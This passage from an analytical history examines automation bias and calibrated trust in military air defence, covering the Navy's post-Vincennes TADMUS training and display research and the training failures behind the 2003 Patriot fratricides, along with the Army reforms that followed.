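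The Vincennes crew quickly came to share the mistaken belief that an F-14 was attacking. If people report only what differs from the leader's account, their silence sounds like agreement. TACT probably helps a crew whose leader has read the situation correctly. To test it on a crew whose leader was wrong, researchers would have had to introduce a false assessment and count how often someone corrected it, and the ratings were not designed to measure that.

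### Building a story and testing it

Critical-thinking training came closest to addressing the mistakes of 3 July. Its designers at Cognitive Technologies, a contractor in Arlington, began by interviewing Navy officers about incidents in the Persian Gulf, the Gulf of Sidra and elsewhere. They concentrated on nine incidents in which an officer had to decide whether to fire at a contact of unknown intent. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, report that less experienced officers often looked only at a track's speed, altitude, range and heading. More experienced officers also asked why the contact's country would attack, why it would choose this ship and this type of aircraft, and how the pilot could have found his target.

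The method is called STEP, for story, test, evaluate and plan. An officer should use it only when the risk of waiting is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences and the situation is unusual. Otherwise he should act at once.

The training's main example came from one of the interviews. In the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, a track suddenly appeared at close range, heading for a US ship. Its speed suggested a military aircraft, and it ignored radio warnings. After two miles it began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attack, but there was time to think and the aircraft might have been American.

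He first built a story in which the aircraft was hostile. Libya claimed those waters and had a reason to defend them. The pilot might have taken off from a Libyan base, stayed low and turned straight towards the ship to strike before its crew was ready.

The officer then tested this story against the facts. An attacker should have kept coming, but this aircraft was circling, and the ship detected no radar emissions from it. Because the true explanation rarely fits every fact, he kept his suspicion and looked for a way to reconcile it with the evidence. He reasoned that if the pilot had come to target the ship and his radar had broken, that would explain both the circling and the lack of emissions.

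The next step was to evaluate the story by asking how much the captain now had to assume for it to be true. A pilot with a broken radar would hardly fly circles in plain view of the ship he had come to attack. So the captain built another story, in which the aircraft was American, its radio was dead and the pilot was flying the triangle that identifies a returning friend. The track was a poor triangle, but the captain found a dead radio and clumsy flying easier to believe than an attacker who stopped to circle.

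He still planned for the possibility that he was wrong. The crew kept watching the aircraft and readied the weapons they would need if it turned towards them. The aircraft was friendly.

Officers learned to find the weak points in a story by imagining an infallible crystal ball that told them their conclusion was false even though all their evidence was true. They had to explain how that could be, then assume the explanation was wrong and find another. On Vincennes, the conclusion was that the track was an F-14, and the main evidence was a military IFF reply. If the conclusion was false and the reply real, another aircraft might have sent it, which is what Fogarty later decided. An officer who thought of that could have ordered a fresh challenge directed at the track itself, but it is unclear whether anyone would have thought of it during a gun battle.

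The method's designers only partly guard against one way it can go wrong. The method tells officers to explain evidence that conflicts with their story before they judge the story, and an officer who stops after the explaining has done roughly what Fogarty thought the Vincennes crew did. Cohen and colleagues compare each explanation to stretching a spring, which should eventually snap back, but the officer has to judge when to give up the story.

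The wider context can also mislead. In one practice scenario, officers usually held fire when Iranian F-4 fighters approached. After an Iranian boat shot at them, most fired when similar F-4s approached, although the rules of engagement, read literally, called for the same response both times. Cohen and colleagues consider this a reasonable use of evidence about Iran's intentions, and they may well be right. But the Vincennes was also fighting Iranian boats when its crew misjudged an airliner coming from Iran.

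The researchers tested the course on active-duty officers at two Navy training facilities, where each trainee played the tactical action officer in DEFTT. They counted how many pieces of conflicting evidence an officer noticed and how many factors he used in arguing about intent. These counts matter for automation bias because someone who looks for evidence against his view is less likely to accept a display unchecked. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each officer's assessment and chosen action with an expert's. In scenarios without a right answer, closer agreement shows that the trainee thinks more like the expert, but not necessarily that he is more accurate.

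McCarthy and colleagues list critical thinking among the methods that experiments had shown to improve performance, again without figures. In an Army trial of a related course, reported by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, the training did not lower officers' confidence in their evaluations. This gives some reassurance that training people to doubt won't make them doubt everything, which could be fatal on a ship under missile attack. But calibrated trust also requires confidence to fall when the evidence is poor, and an average can't show whether it did.

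### Letting the team find its own mistakes

Most Navy exercises end with a debriefing in which an instructor tells the team what it did wrong. In Team Dimensional Training, the team assesses more of its own performance. Johnston and colleagues describe the sequence they planned to use. A team starts with a briefing on the situation and then runs the scenario, while observers note good and bad examples of teamwork under four headings: information exchange, communication, supporting behaviour, and initiative and leadership. Afterwards the team reviews the main events and how it handled them. An instructor then leads a discussion under the four headings, in which members recall specific moments and decide what to change. In the next round the captain runs the briefing, using the goals from the last debriefing, and leads the discussion himself.

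In one practice problem, the rules required a crew to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Persian Gulf, however, an aircraft can come within weapons range while still in that airspace. Inexperienced teams often mishandled this. In a replay, they can stop at the decision, discuss it, and agree on what to do next time.

Researchers in Orlando had developed and validated the method earlier in the programme, according to Johnston and colleagues, who give no figures for the validation. Their account shows that to learn from its errors, a team needs to compare what it believed and said at the time with what was on the scope, and the replay let members do this. For a Navy crew, that comparison is the most useful lesson in when to trust a spoken report and when to check the console. But the four headings cover how people treat each other,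 and none covers whether anyone checked the console. The captain sets the goals, so he could add that question.

### A display that explained itself

While Navy researchers in Orlando trained crews, those in San Diego built a screen for the captain and the tactical action officer. It showed labelled figures for the selected track and plotted its altitude, speed, course and range over time, so that an officer could see at once whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral Crowe had asked for much the same thing in 1988. Another panel listed the actions the rules called for and the earliest and latest points at which each would work. The screen also ranked the tracks by urgency.

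The computer also classed each track as a threat or a non-threat. A panel called the basis for assessment listed the evidence for that judgment, the evidence against it and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. The panel served the same purpose as the crystal ball, except that the computer supplied some of the reasons for doubt. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison expected it to reduce bias and the number of fratricides.

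The designers distinguished between a display that only gives instructions and one that also shows the reasons for them. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, and the designers kept it available. In most respects this is good design for calibrated trust. But the system's conclusion appeared next to the track's basic figures, while the evidence was in another panel, so an officer in a hurry could accept the conclusion without reading the evidence.

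Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested the prototype screen on eight expert teams, which used their existing displays either alone or with it. With the screen, teams talked significantly less to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early in the scenario and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Their summary does not give the sizes of these differences.

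The result is encouraging, especially the early identification. The count of defensive actions is harder to interpret without knowing how the same teams treated harmless aircraft, because a crew can raise the count by acting more quickly against everything. The display also took its data directly from the program that generated the scenario. At sea it would depend on radars, receivers and human reports, including the occasional IFF reply from the wrong aircraft, so officers had fewer reasons to doubt it in the laboratory than they would on a ship.

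### Display and training together

By the late 1990s the researchers had tested displays and training separately and wanted to measure their combined effect. Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams working in the ordinary simulator with eight given the new display and a short course. The subjects were officers preparing to become department heads, each with at least 48 hours of experience with DEFTT. Every team would run four 30-minute Gulf scenarios.

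Teaching all of the programme's methods would have taken about 12½ hours. The trial allowed 5½: 2½ hours learning decision skills, based partly on STEP, at a computer, half an hour on teamwork, and 2½ hours practising with the display and debriefing. The captain and the tactical action officer also took a 45-minute tutorial on the display.

The experiment could show whether the display and training together helped, but not which of them was responsible. Five teams had used the display without the training in 1998, but mainly to try out the procedure, so they provided little evidence for separating the two effects. The experimental teams also spent two days on the trial and the control teams only one, so extra practice and attention might explain some of any gain. Four teams had completed the experiment by June 1999, but the results were not yet available.

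The researchers planned to use a camera to follow the tactical action officer's eyes and record which parts of the display he looked at during the critical minutes. They intended to use the data to estimate mental workload and to see which panels officers used. The data could also have shown whether he read the evidence against the computer's assessment before acting on it, which is one of the most direct ways to observe automation bias.

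### Did anyone measure reliance on the machine?

TADMUS researchers described measures of teamwork, timeliness, workload, number of messages and agreement with experts. None of these measures counts how often an officer accepted the computer's assessment when it was wrong, or rejected it when it was right. For the last trial, the researchers planned to ask officers how useful they found the display, but people can find a display useful and still rely on it too much.

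A crew's accuracy doesn't measure how much it relies on a computer. If a computer labels 100 tracks as threat or non-threat and gets 90 right, a crew that accepts every label also gets 90 right. A crew that checks the labels, accepts 85 of the 90 correct ones and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones gets 91 right. The two crews are almost equally accurate, but the first accepted all of the computer's errors and the second accepted 40% of them. If the ship then sails somewhere that makes the computer wrong more often, the first crew's accuracy will fall by as much as the computer's, while the second crew will catch some of the extra errors.

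To tell these crews apart, an experimenter has to know the truth about each track and sometimes make the computer wrong on purpose. DEFTT was built to allow something like this. Hutchins and Duffy write that it could selectively degrade the simulated sensors and show either the true situation or only what an operator would see. The main experiments instead varied the number of contacts and the ambiguity of the information. In TACT the computer offered no judgments, so teams could overtrust or undertrust only the advice that came from people.

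For the Navy, reliance on people was arguably more urgent to measure after Vincennes. A direct test would play a false report of a descent over the headsets and record who looked at the text panel. The planned research moved away from such a test. Hutchins and Kowalski had noticed that good captains did worse when weak support teams passed information late or in the wrong form. To make the data comparable, they proposed replacing the four supporting sailors with trained staff who would perform at a steady standard. This would suit a study of how two senior officers use a display, but it would also remove the unreliable human reports that the officers most needed to practise judging.

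### What reached the fleet

DEFTT, the simulator that TADMUS built, was the clearest example of the research moving into training. By 1999 it was part of the regular six-month course for future department heads at the Surface Warfare Officers School, and the experiment's control group did a version of that course's usual exercises. Many future tactical action officers therefore practised handling ambiguous air contacts on the simulator.

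Team Dimensional Training also moved from the laboratory to ships, where a separate Navy programme refined it for training and supporting instructors. It suited ships because it took half an hour and a booklet, and a crew could use it after any exercise. McCarthy and colleagues wanted to put the other classroom material on a computer for schools and ships, largely because budgets and crews were shrinking, overseas operations were increasing, and a computer could take over some of the instructors' work. They also expected training to become shorter and more consistent, but that was an expectation, not a measured result, and a student alone at a computer can't practise with a team.

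The decision-support display was still a prototype in 1999. Officers in the last trial used it alongside the simulated Aegis consoles, and the two systems did not exchange data. So after a decade, the part of TADMUS most like the display change Crowe had requested was the furthest from use on ships.

All the experiments described here took place in simulators ashore. Hutchins and Duffy planned to evaluate the display in exercises at sea, and Green expected promising training methods to be tested there too. It is unclear whether either happened, or whether anyone compared ships whose crews had taken the training with ships whose crews had not.

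## How Patriot crews were taught to trust the system, 1991 to 2003

In the 1990s, while Navy researchers studied how officers judge an ambiguous contact, the Army taught Patriot crews to leave more of that judgment to the computer. This was a change from January 1984, when the Army first fielded Patriot and instructed crews in its tactical guidance not to use automatic mode.

### A mode borrowed from nuclear defence

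An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley, who worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s, that the company had adapted the firing logic behind its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where a computer has many more chances to mistake one object for another.

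Even before 1984, some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to fight. Early studies did not support this, at least for attacks by aircraft. Hawley and his colleagues found the firing logic too "brittle", or unable to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators also had few chances to influence an engagement once it was under way. The Army kept automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

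From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because people could not work through the steps of engaging a missile in time. The number of Scuds they hit is disputed. The physicist Theodore Postol told a House committee in April 1992 that optical evidence indicated a high miss rate. Hawley does not settle the matter, but he says that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that this self-congratulation led to unwarranted trust in automatic mode.

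The war had also produced anecdotal reports of automatic mode misidentifying tracks and nearly causing fratricide. No crew shot down a friendly aircraft, however, and the Army did not act on the reports.

### The warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on an automation project for the air defence community at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air defence school. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but failed to persuade them. To focus his argument, he wrote a paper summarising what psychologists then knew about people and automation, but did not publish it at the time. After the shootdowns he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

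That compliment is hard to check, because the paper reached print only in 2005, with newer research added. The published version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), warns that operators who believe a system is always right will skip checks they ought to make. It cites a 1996 study for this, so it is unclear whether the 1992 draft included it. Other warnings rest on older work. A 1984 government report had found that operators replaced by a machine are slower to notice a fault and to take over. Research from 1982 showed that even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had written in 1987 that automated systems might be "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work by hand, and asked where their successors would learn those skills.

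A report on work done in 1992 and 1993 gives firmer evidence of what Hawley thought at the time. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, Hawley (1994) named Patriot among the weapons whose operators were becoming supervisors of a computer. He warned that they could lose track of the situation, lose their skills through disuse, and then react too slowly when something abnormal happened. He predicted fairly well how people would fail, but not which aircraft the computer would misidentify.

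The same report contains a good reason why the Army might have ignored him. Hawley wrote that the time available in air defence was "simply too short" to do without computer support. He also admitted that nobody knew how to keep operators meaningfully involved without giving up some of the benefits of automation or introducing new kinds of error. He proposed a simulator in which to study the problem, but a commander who read the report in 1994 would have found no method for training a crew.

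### What crews learned and what nobody told them

After the Gulf War, according to Hawley, the Army reduced the experience level of its Patriot crews and cut both individual and crew training. He gives no figures for these reductions. In his 2007 review, he describes an organisation that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

He seems to have taken the phrase from the Army's classified board of inquiry reports. The RAF board that investigated the loss of the Tornado used nearly the same words in the Ministry of Defence summary, and listed both the firing doctrine and the training as contributory factors. The two inquiries shared information, so their similar wording doesn't count as two independent findings. But the RAF board had the crew's witness statements and reached its own conclusion about what the training lacked.

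This attitude was more harmful because it was not rare for Patriot to confuse one kind of object with another, and the Army had reason to know that. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and kept looking for technical solutions such as more artificial intelligence. Information about the errors did not reach operator training or the written tactics. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a ballistic or anti-radiation missile, but it did so twice in 2003.

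The Army assumed that operators would make up for these errors, but nobody tested whether they could, and the crews did not know the computer made such mistakes. Hawley also criticizes his own profession, human factors. He reviewed about 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that they had concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires. When tests did reveal a human performance problem, officials tended to call it an isolated training issue that schools or units could fix later, but usually nobody did.

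Training consisted largely of rote drills. Units taught the air battle much as they taught soldiers to pack up, move and set up a battery, as a routine to master. The Army's board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Commanders judged crews by how well they performed the routines, so crews that were good at them scored well and believed they were ready for combat.

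Such scores could mislead. In a hypothetical drill with ten tracks, all of them real missiles, a crew that fires at everything the computer marks as a missile scores ten out of ten. A crew that checks each track against other evidence can't do better and will be slower. If the instructor makes two of the tracks friendly aircraft that the computer has misclassified, the unquestioning crew shoots down both and its score drops. According to the RAF board, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms.

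Certification reinforced the problem, because training before the war, Hawley says, focused too much on certifying crews for the unit's operational rota and too little on building their skills. A unit that must staff its stations day and night has an obvious interest in certifying people quickly. The Army's assignment practices also put inexperienced soldiers in key posts in the battery's control station and the battalion's command post, where someone would have to notice that a track labeled as a missile was actually an aircraft.

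The board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal to place in the hands of "crews trained to such a limited standard". It also criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology", and called for the Army to re-examine how much expertise the system required. The RAF board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". Both can be right, because the crew had met the Army's standard and the standard was too low.

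The Army's board reports are known mainly through Hawley's quotations. He had warned against automatic mode in 1992 and had some reason to favor an explanation that vindicated him. But his account of the training agrees with the RAF board's, and the Defense Science Board also recommended more training on confusing and surprising scenarios. The claim that the Army cut training and experience after 1991 has much less support, since neither the RAF board nor the Defense Science Board is known to have addressed it.

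### The case for trusting the machine

The old approach made some sense. Patriot's main job in 2003 was to protect troops from ballistic missiles, and the Army had prepared for a heavy attack in which a crew that examined every track would let missiles through. Crews also had very little time. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado shootdown at less than 10 seconds, while the RAF board put it at about a minute. Hawley doesn't explain what his figure measures. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could try to reach its headquarters through the neighbouring battery's radio, but a crew with ten seconds could do little more than accept or reject what was on the display.

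According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriots destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged and left six others alone because of where they were predicted to land. Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, that the Army uniformly praised the system.

Nine successes are a small sample. If each engagement had only a 72% chance of succeeding, nine in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. They are also weak evidence about the crews, because every track really was a missile. But any rule that slowed the crews down might have made some of those nine engagements fail, and missiles that got through could have killed more people than the two fratricides did.

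Another argument in the Army's defence comes from Hawley himself, who concluded that people are very poor at supervising automated systems and that it may be unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. If so, longer training might have helped less than the Army's critics hoped, and the money might have been better spent on the software. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile would probably have saved the Tornado, whatever the Patriot crew believed about the system.

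The case for speed is strongest for ballistic missiles, though, and the crews applied the same trust to every track. A heavy ballistic missile attack did not require a crew to believe an anti-radiation missile alarm from a track descending towards a friendly airfield, or the Army to withhold the test results. A crew can fire quickly at most tracks and still know the one or two patterns that should make it hesitate.

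### Launchers on standby

On 24 March, soon after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery in Iraq whose radar had locked onto it. The missile damaged the radar and injured no Americans. AP reported that Central Command promised to look for changes in procedure that would protect both aircrews and Patriot crews.

Commanders in the field made a simple change by having their units put the launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify objects, but it could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted that pause for a "second look" at the track.

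| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if a person authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless a person stops it |

The weakness is in automatic mode, where bringing the launchers to ready starts an attack on any track the computer takes for a missile. In semi-automatic mode, it is only a preparation, and a crew can do it while still deciding what the track is. On 2 April, radar interference put a false missile track on the system. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," either not knowing that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgetting it under pressure. The shot that followed destroyed the F/A-18.

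So the new procedure had turned a routine order into an order to fire without changing its wording. Headquarters gave the order, but the setting that determined its effect was at the batteries. The procedure also worked against its own purpose, because anyone who sees a missile coming wants the launchers ready at once, before taking a second look. Even on a second look, the false track would have looked like a missile unless someone questioned why the computer had classified it as one or asked what friendly aircraft were nearby, and the crews had not practised either.

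Running the new procedure once in a simulator, with a false missile track and the batteries in automatic mode, would probably have exposed the problem, because the first order to bring launchers to ready would have produced a simulated launch. But the shootdowns were less than two weeks apart, in the middle of an invasion, and commanders had few alternatives. Semi-automatic mode would have let them decide on each track, but it was too slow for ballistic missiles. The standby order was meant to keep the speed of automatic mode while requiring human consent to fire, but the equipment did not yet allow both.

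Hawley's accounts of this sequence are not entirely consistent. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that standby became standard practice in some units after the "fratricides", in the plural. If it began only after the F/A-18 was lost, it can't have caused that loss. In 2017 he stated explicitly that the F/A-18 was shot down under the standby arrangement. The 2017 account is more detailed, so it is probably right. Perhaps a few units adopted standby after the first shootdown and others after the second.

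Central Command didn't mention standby in its public summary. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it blamed operators at two batteries, who both reported an incoming missile, and said that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, which it didn't identify. This seems to conflict with Hawley's view that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be true if the violated procedure was the new one, but the summary is too brief to tell.

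An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director, concluding that there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley called this hindsight and thought the reprimand unwarranted. The board may have been right about the evidence, but the Army's inquiry had found that the training did not teach the kind of judgment needed to recognize a false missile track within seconds and act on it.

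### The Air Force takes over the decision

Patriot units operate under Air Force control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired on its own authority under the self-defence rules. After the F/A-18 was lost, according to Hawley, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

Unlike the standby order, this rule did not depend on the crews understanding their equipment. They had no new switch settings to remember, and a false track could not lead to a launch without approval from outside the unit. But the rule treated missile alarms and supposed anti-radiation missiles the same way, although the two had very different records in that campaign. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and he thinks the decision effectively took Patriot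 out of the fight.

Patriots fired no more missiles during the campaign and shot down no more friendly aircraft. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for them to engage. If it had, a crew would have had to wait for a distant headquarters, break the rule, or let the missile land. In terms of calibrated trust, the Air Force had replaced overtrust with undertrust, and only luck kept this from doing harm. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

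## What the Army changed, 2003 to 2007

The Air Force's rule kept Patriot crews from firing without approval, but it did not help them recognize when their computer was likely to be wrong. Two groups advised the Army on that problem. From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance, and Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory then studied why crews had trusted the computer so completely. The Army followed their advice on equipment much more than their advice on training.

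### Three shortfalls in a successful defence

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success, counting eight of its nine ballistic missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles and to protect itself from anti-radiation missiles, but not to defend against aircraft. The board listed three shortfalls behind the fratricides, but cautioned that there were often too few data to determine exact causes.

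One was IFF. Mode 4, the coded military form of the challenge and reply, performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it, and recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The board also found that batteries knew too little about what other radars could see. People tended to assume that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft routinely shared data and matched their tracks. In Iraq the communication links and the means of matching tracks were "simply not there", and a battery could be "very much alone". Its closest contact was battalion headquarters, and that link was sometimes weak.

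The remaining shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy. The system ran largely automatically, which the board thought was a poor match for Iraq. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which meant changing software, displays and training. The board's full report is classified, but Hawley quotes an unclassified passage in which the board asked for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

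Repairing Mode 4 was overdue, but it might not have saved either jet. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, in which case it could not have replied to any IFF challenge. According to Hawley, the crews that shot down the Hornet were reacting to a ballistic missile that did not exist, so they had no reason to send a challenge. A shared view of the airspace would have helped more directly in both cases. Someone with the wider air picture might have told the first battery that a Tornado was due home, and warned the batteries near Karbala that friendly jets were close to their supposed missile.

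The advice on operator control was harder to follow because the board expected future wars to be more demanding, with aircraft and missiles attacking at once. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews in 2005 that operators could probably have more say in the decision to fire without adding too much time, but the article gives no measurements to support this. A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, said the report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. This is compatible with the board's criticism, which was about how well the design suited Iraq.

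### General Vane's question

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the air defence branch had got into a position where such shootdowns were almost inevitable. The boards of inquiry had already established what happened in each one, and he did not want that work repeated. He suspected operators' "lack of vigilance", "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and "absolute trust in automation".

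The fratricide rate of two in eleven engagements, or 18%, prompted Vane to ask how crews came to make the two mistakes. The rate is a poor measure of the crews because its denominator depends mostly on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriots had engaged 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have produced a rate of about 2%, but his question would have been just as good.

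The resulting Patriot Vigilance project was a case study. Over the summer and autumn of 2004, the team read the boards' papers, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate. It briefed Vane in October. A case study can trace how one decision led to another, but it can't measure how much each contributed. Vane's wording also gave the team a strong hint about what to look for.

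Hawley describes the findings as a chain of causes that starts with what psychologists call undisciplined automation, in which designers automate a function, and users adopt it, without enough regard for how it affects the people involved. Operators are left with whatever the machine can't handle. Patriot's developers had paid little explicit attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how to train someone for them. They also had not worked out how reliably the computer and crew would make decisions together.

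The other causes were failings already familiar from the 1990s: test results that never reached the crews, faith in the technology, rote drills and inexperienced soldiers in key posts. According to Hawley, these failings led operators to trust the system too much, and he put little of the blame on the operators themselves.

This chain of causes explains the Tornado shootdown better than the Hornet shootdown. Overtrust can explain why people near Karbala believed in a false missile, but not the launch, which Hawley himself says followed from a misunderstood order. His chain also leaves out the Tornado's transponder and the battery's missing communications equipment. He wanted to point the Army towards things it could fix, and that probably affected which causes he emphasised.

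The team recommended that the Army re-examine its use of automation, the operators' role and the chain of command, so that soldiers would make the firing decisions. The team also recommended developing more expert crews and reconsidering how much expertise the system required.

Hawley writes that the Defense Science Board reinforced these conclusions, and the agreement is some evidence for them. The board finished its work four months before he briefed Vane, so it was not following him. But the two groups were not fully independent, because both dealt with Colonel Rob Jassey, who oversaw Patriot for the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. Jassey briefed the board on friendly fire in October 2003 and on training in March 2004. He later asked Hawley's team for two more reports, one on designing for human control and one on training, to show the air defence community "what right looks like".

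### What the training reports asked for

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) point out in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that engineers automate a task because they think the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to notice when the machine is wrong. They propose managing the risk of missed errors through better design and training.

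Operators first need a mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets them predict what it will do. Without one, people follow instructions successfully until something unexpected happens. For instance, an operator who knows that Patriot classifies tracks largely by how they fly could predict that it might mistake a jet descending towards a friendly airfield for an anti-radiation missile. Trainees who aren't taught a model will form their own, and it may be wrong, as the Patriot crews' was in 2003.

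Hawley and colleagues also want operators to learn what psychologists call situation-specific trust, which means recognising the situations in which the machine is suspect. Two of the researchers behind this idea, Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman, had also helped design the Navy's critical-thinking course. To apply it to Patriot, the Army would have to test the system until it failed, find out why, and tell crews what it had learned. Hawley and colleagues ask developers to be "brutally honest" about reliability, but admit it is unclear whether even well-prepared operators could make the necessary judgments.

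They recommend building this skill through deliberate practice, in which a trainee works on specific weaknesses under an expert who gives frequent feedback. Much of the training they saw in Patriot units was closer to free play, with crews running a scenario without close supervision. They think a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to game it. Harder scenarios should let crews make mistakes and learn from them. The debriefing should explain why a decision was good or bad, since a replay alone won't change how people think.

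Hawley and colleagues support the science board's call for surprises but warn against copying the events of 2003. A surprise that appears in every course becomes another drill, and crews may assume the few examples they have practised cover everything that can go wrong. They also describe a "fine line between blind faith and wholesale mistrust", and frequent surprises could push crews into mistrust. If half the alarms in training are false, a crew may expect the same in war, when nearly all the alarms in a heavy attack would be real. Instructors would have to teach the conditions that make an error likely and tell crews that the exercises contain far more errors than combat would.

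They also want different standards, because a trainee can pass every individual task in order and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle. They would keep task checks for early training, then judge crews on the whole job, using scenarios of known difficulty.

All of this takes time. The authors cite one estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity, and another of 10,000. They compared preparation for Patriot with two other jobs:

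| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller, en route centre | 28 to 40 months |

The American figures are even lower if only practice at fighting an air battle counts. The enlisted operator's course lasted 19 weeks, and more than half of it covered maintenance, which leaves fewer than 380 hours on air battles at 40 hours a week. Four months of learning on the job adds about 700 hours at most, for a total of roughly a fifth of the 5,000 hours.

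The comparison with Israel is less direct than it looks because the 31 months include a general course for new officers and long periods of ordinary duty as a junior crew member. It also covers only how long crews prepare and gives no evidence of how often they misjudge a track. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either benchmark is right. But Israeli operators also had to keep passing practical exams after they qualified, and they were automatically removed from alert duty if they failed one. The Army could have adopted these exams and the removal rule without adding two years to anyone's training.

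The following year, Hawley and Mares (2007) turned these ideas into a guide for battalion commanders, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*. They divide training into two stages. Crews first acquire routine expertise, the ability to handle ordinary situations well. They then develop adaptive expertise, the ability to notice that a situation is not ordinary and start solving the problem instead of following the routine. For the second stage, Hawley and Mares recommend training intact crews and including the teamwork training that airlines use to help crews catch each other's mistakes.

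The guide's example is the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery. Its soldiers worked through twelve levels, called tables, and had to reach Table VIII within 180 days of joining the unit and Table XII within 270. People interviewed for the Patriot Vigilance project often described Table VIII, the Army's entry-level standard for crews, as a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares praise the battalion's programme for moving from simple to complex tasks, but doubt that soldiers could gain the necessary expertise in 270 days. They tell commanders to stop treating certified crews as qualified.

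### A drill and an exercise built to their advice

According to the battalion's task list, a crew earned Table VIII by scouting a site, moving the battery there, setting it up, fighting hostile aircraft and ballistic missiles in a simulated battle of medium intensity, reloading missiles and running a command post. Each soldier needed a "Go" on every task for his position. The crew also had to know its unit's tactics and work with orders on the use of airspace. But the air battle tasks mention only hostile aircraft and ballistic missiles, and no task on the list requires a crew to decide whether the computer has classified a track correctly.

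An exercise that followed the reports' advice would start with that missing skill. For example, the crew of a battery guarding an airfield might see an anti-radiation missile coming towards it on the display, without knowing which of several versions of the exercise it was in. Some sessions would use a ballistic missile alarm instead, so that crews couldn't learn that one symbol always means trouble.

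| What the track really is | What the crew could find out | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly jet with a dead transponder | Headquarters expects an aircraft home on that route | Hold fire |
| A real anti-radiation missile | No friendly aircraft is due, and the track keeps coming at the radar | Fire |
| A false ballistic missile track caused by interference | Headquarters knows of the interference and of friendly jets nearby | Hold fire |
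| One of many real ballistic missiles | Warnings of a large attack have already arrived | Fire at once |

Firing is correct only in the second and fourth cases, so a crew that always fires or never fires gets two of the four right. Only a crew that uses the outside information can do better. The instructor records what the crew asked, whom it asked and how long it took, because a correct guess shouldn't count as good judgment. In the debriefing, the crew explains why it believed or doubted the symbol, and the instructor shows what evidence was available at each moment. The next session changes the route, the fault and the time available.

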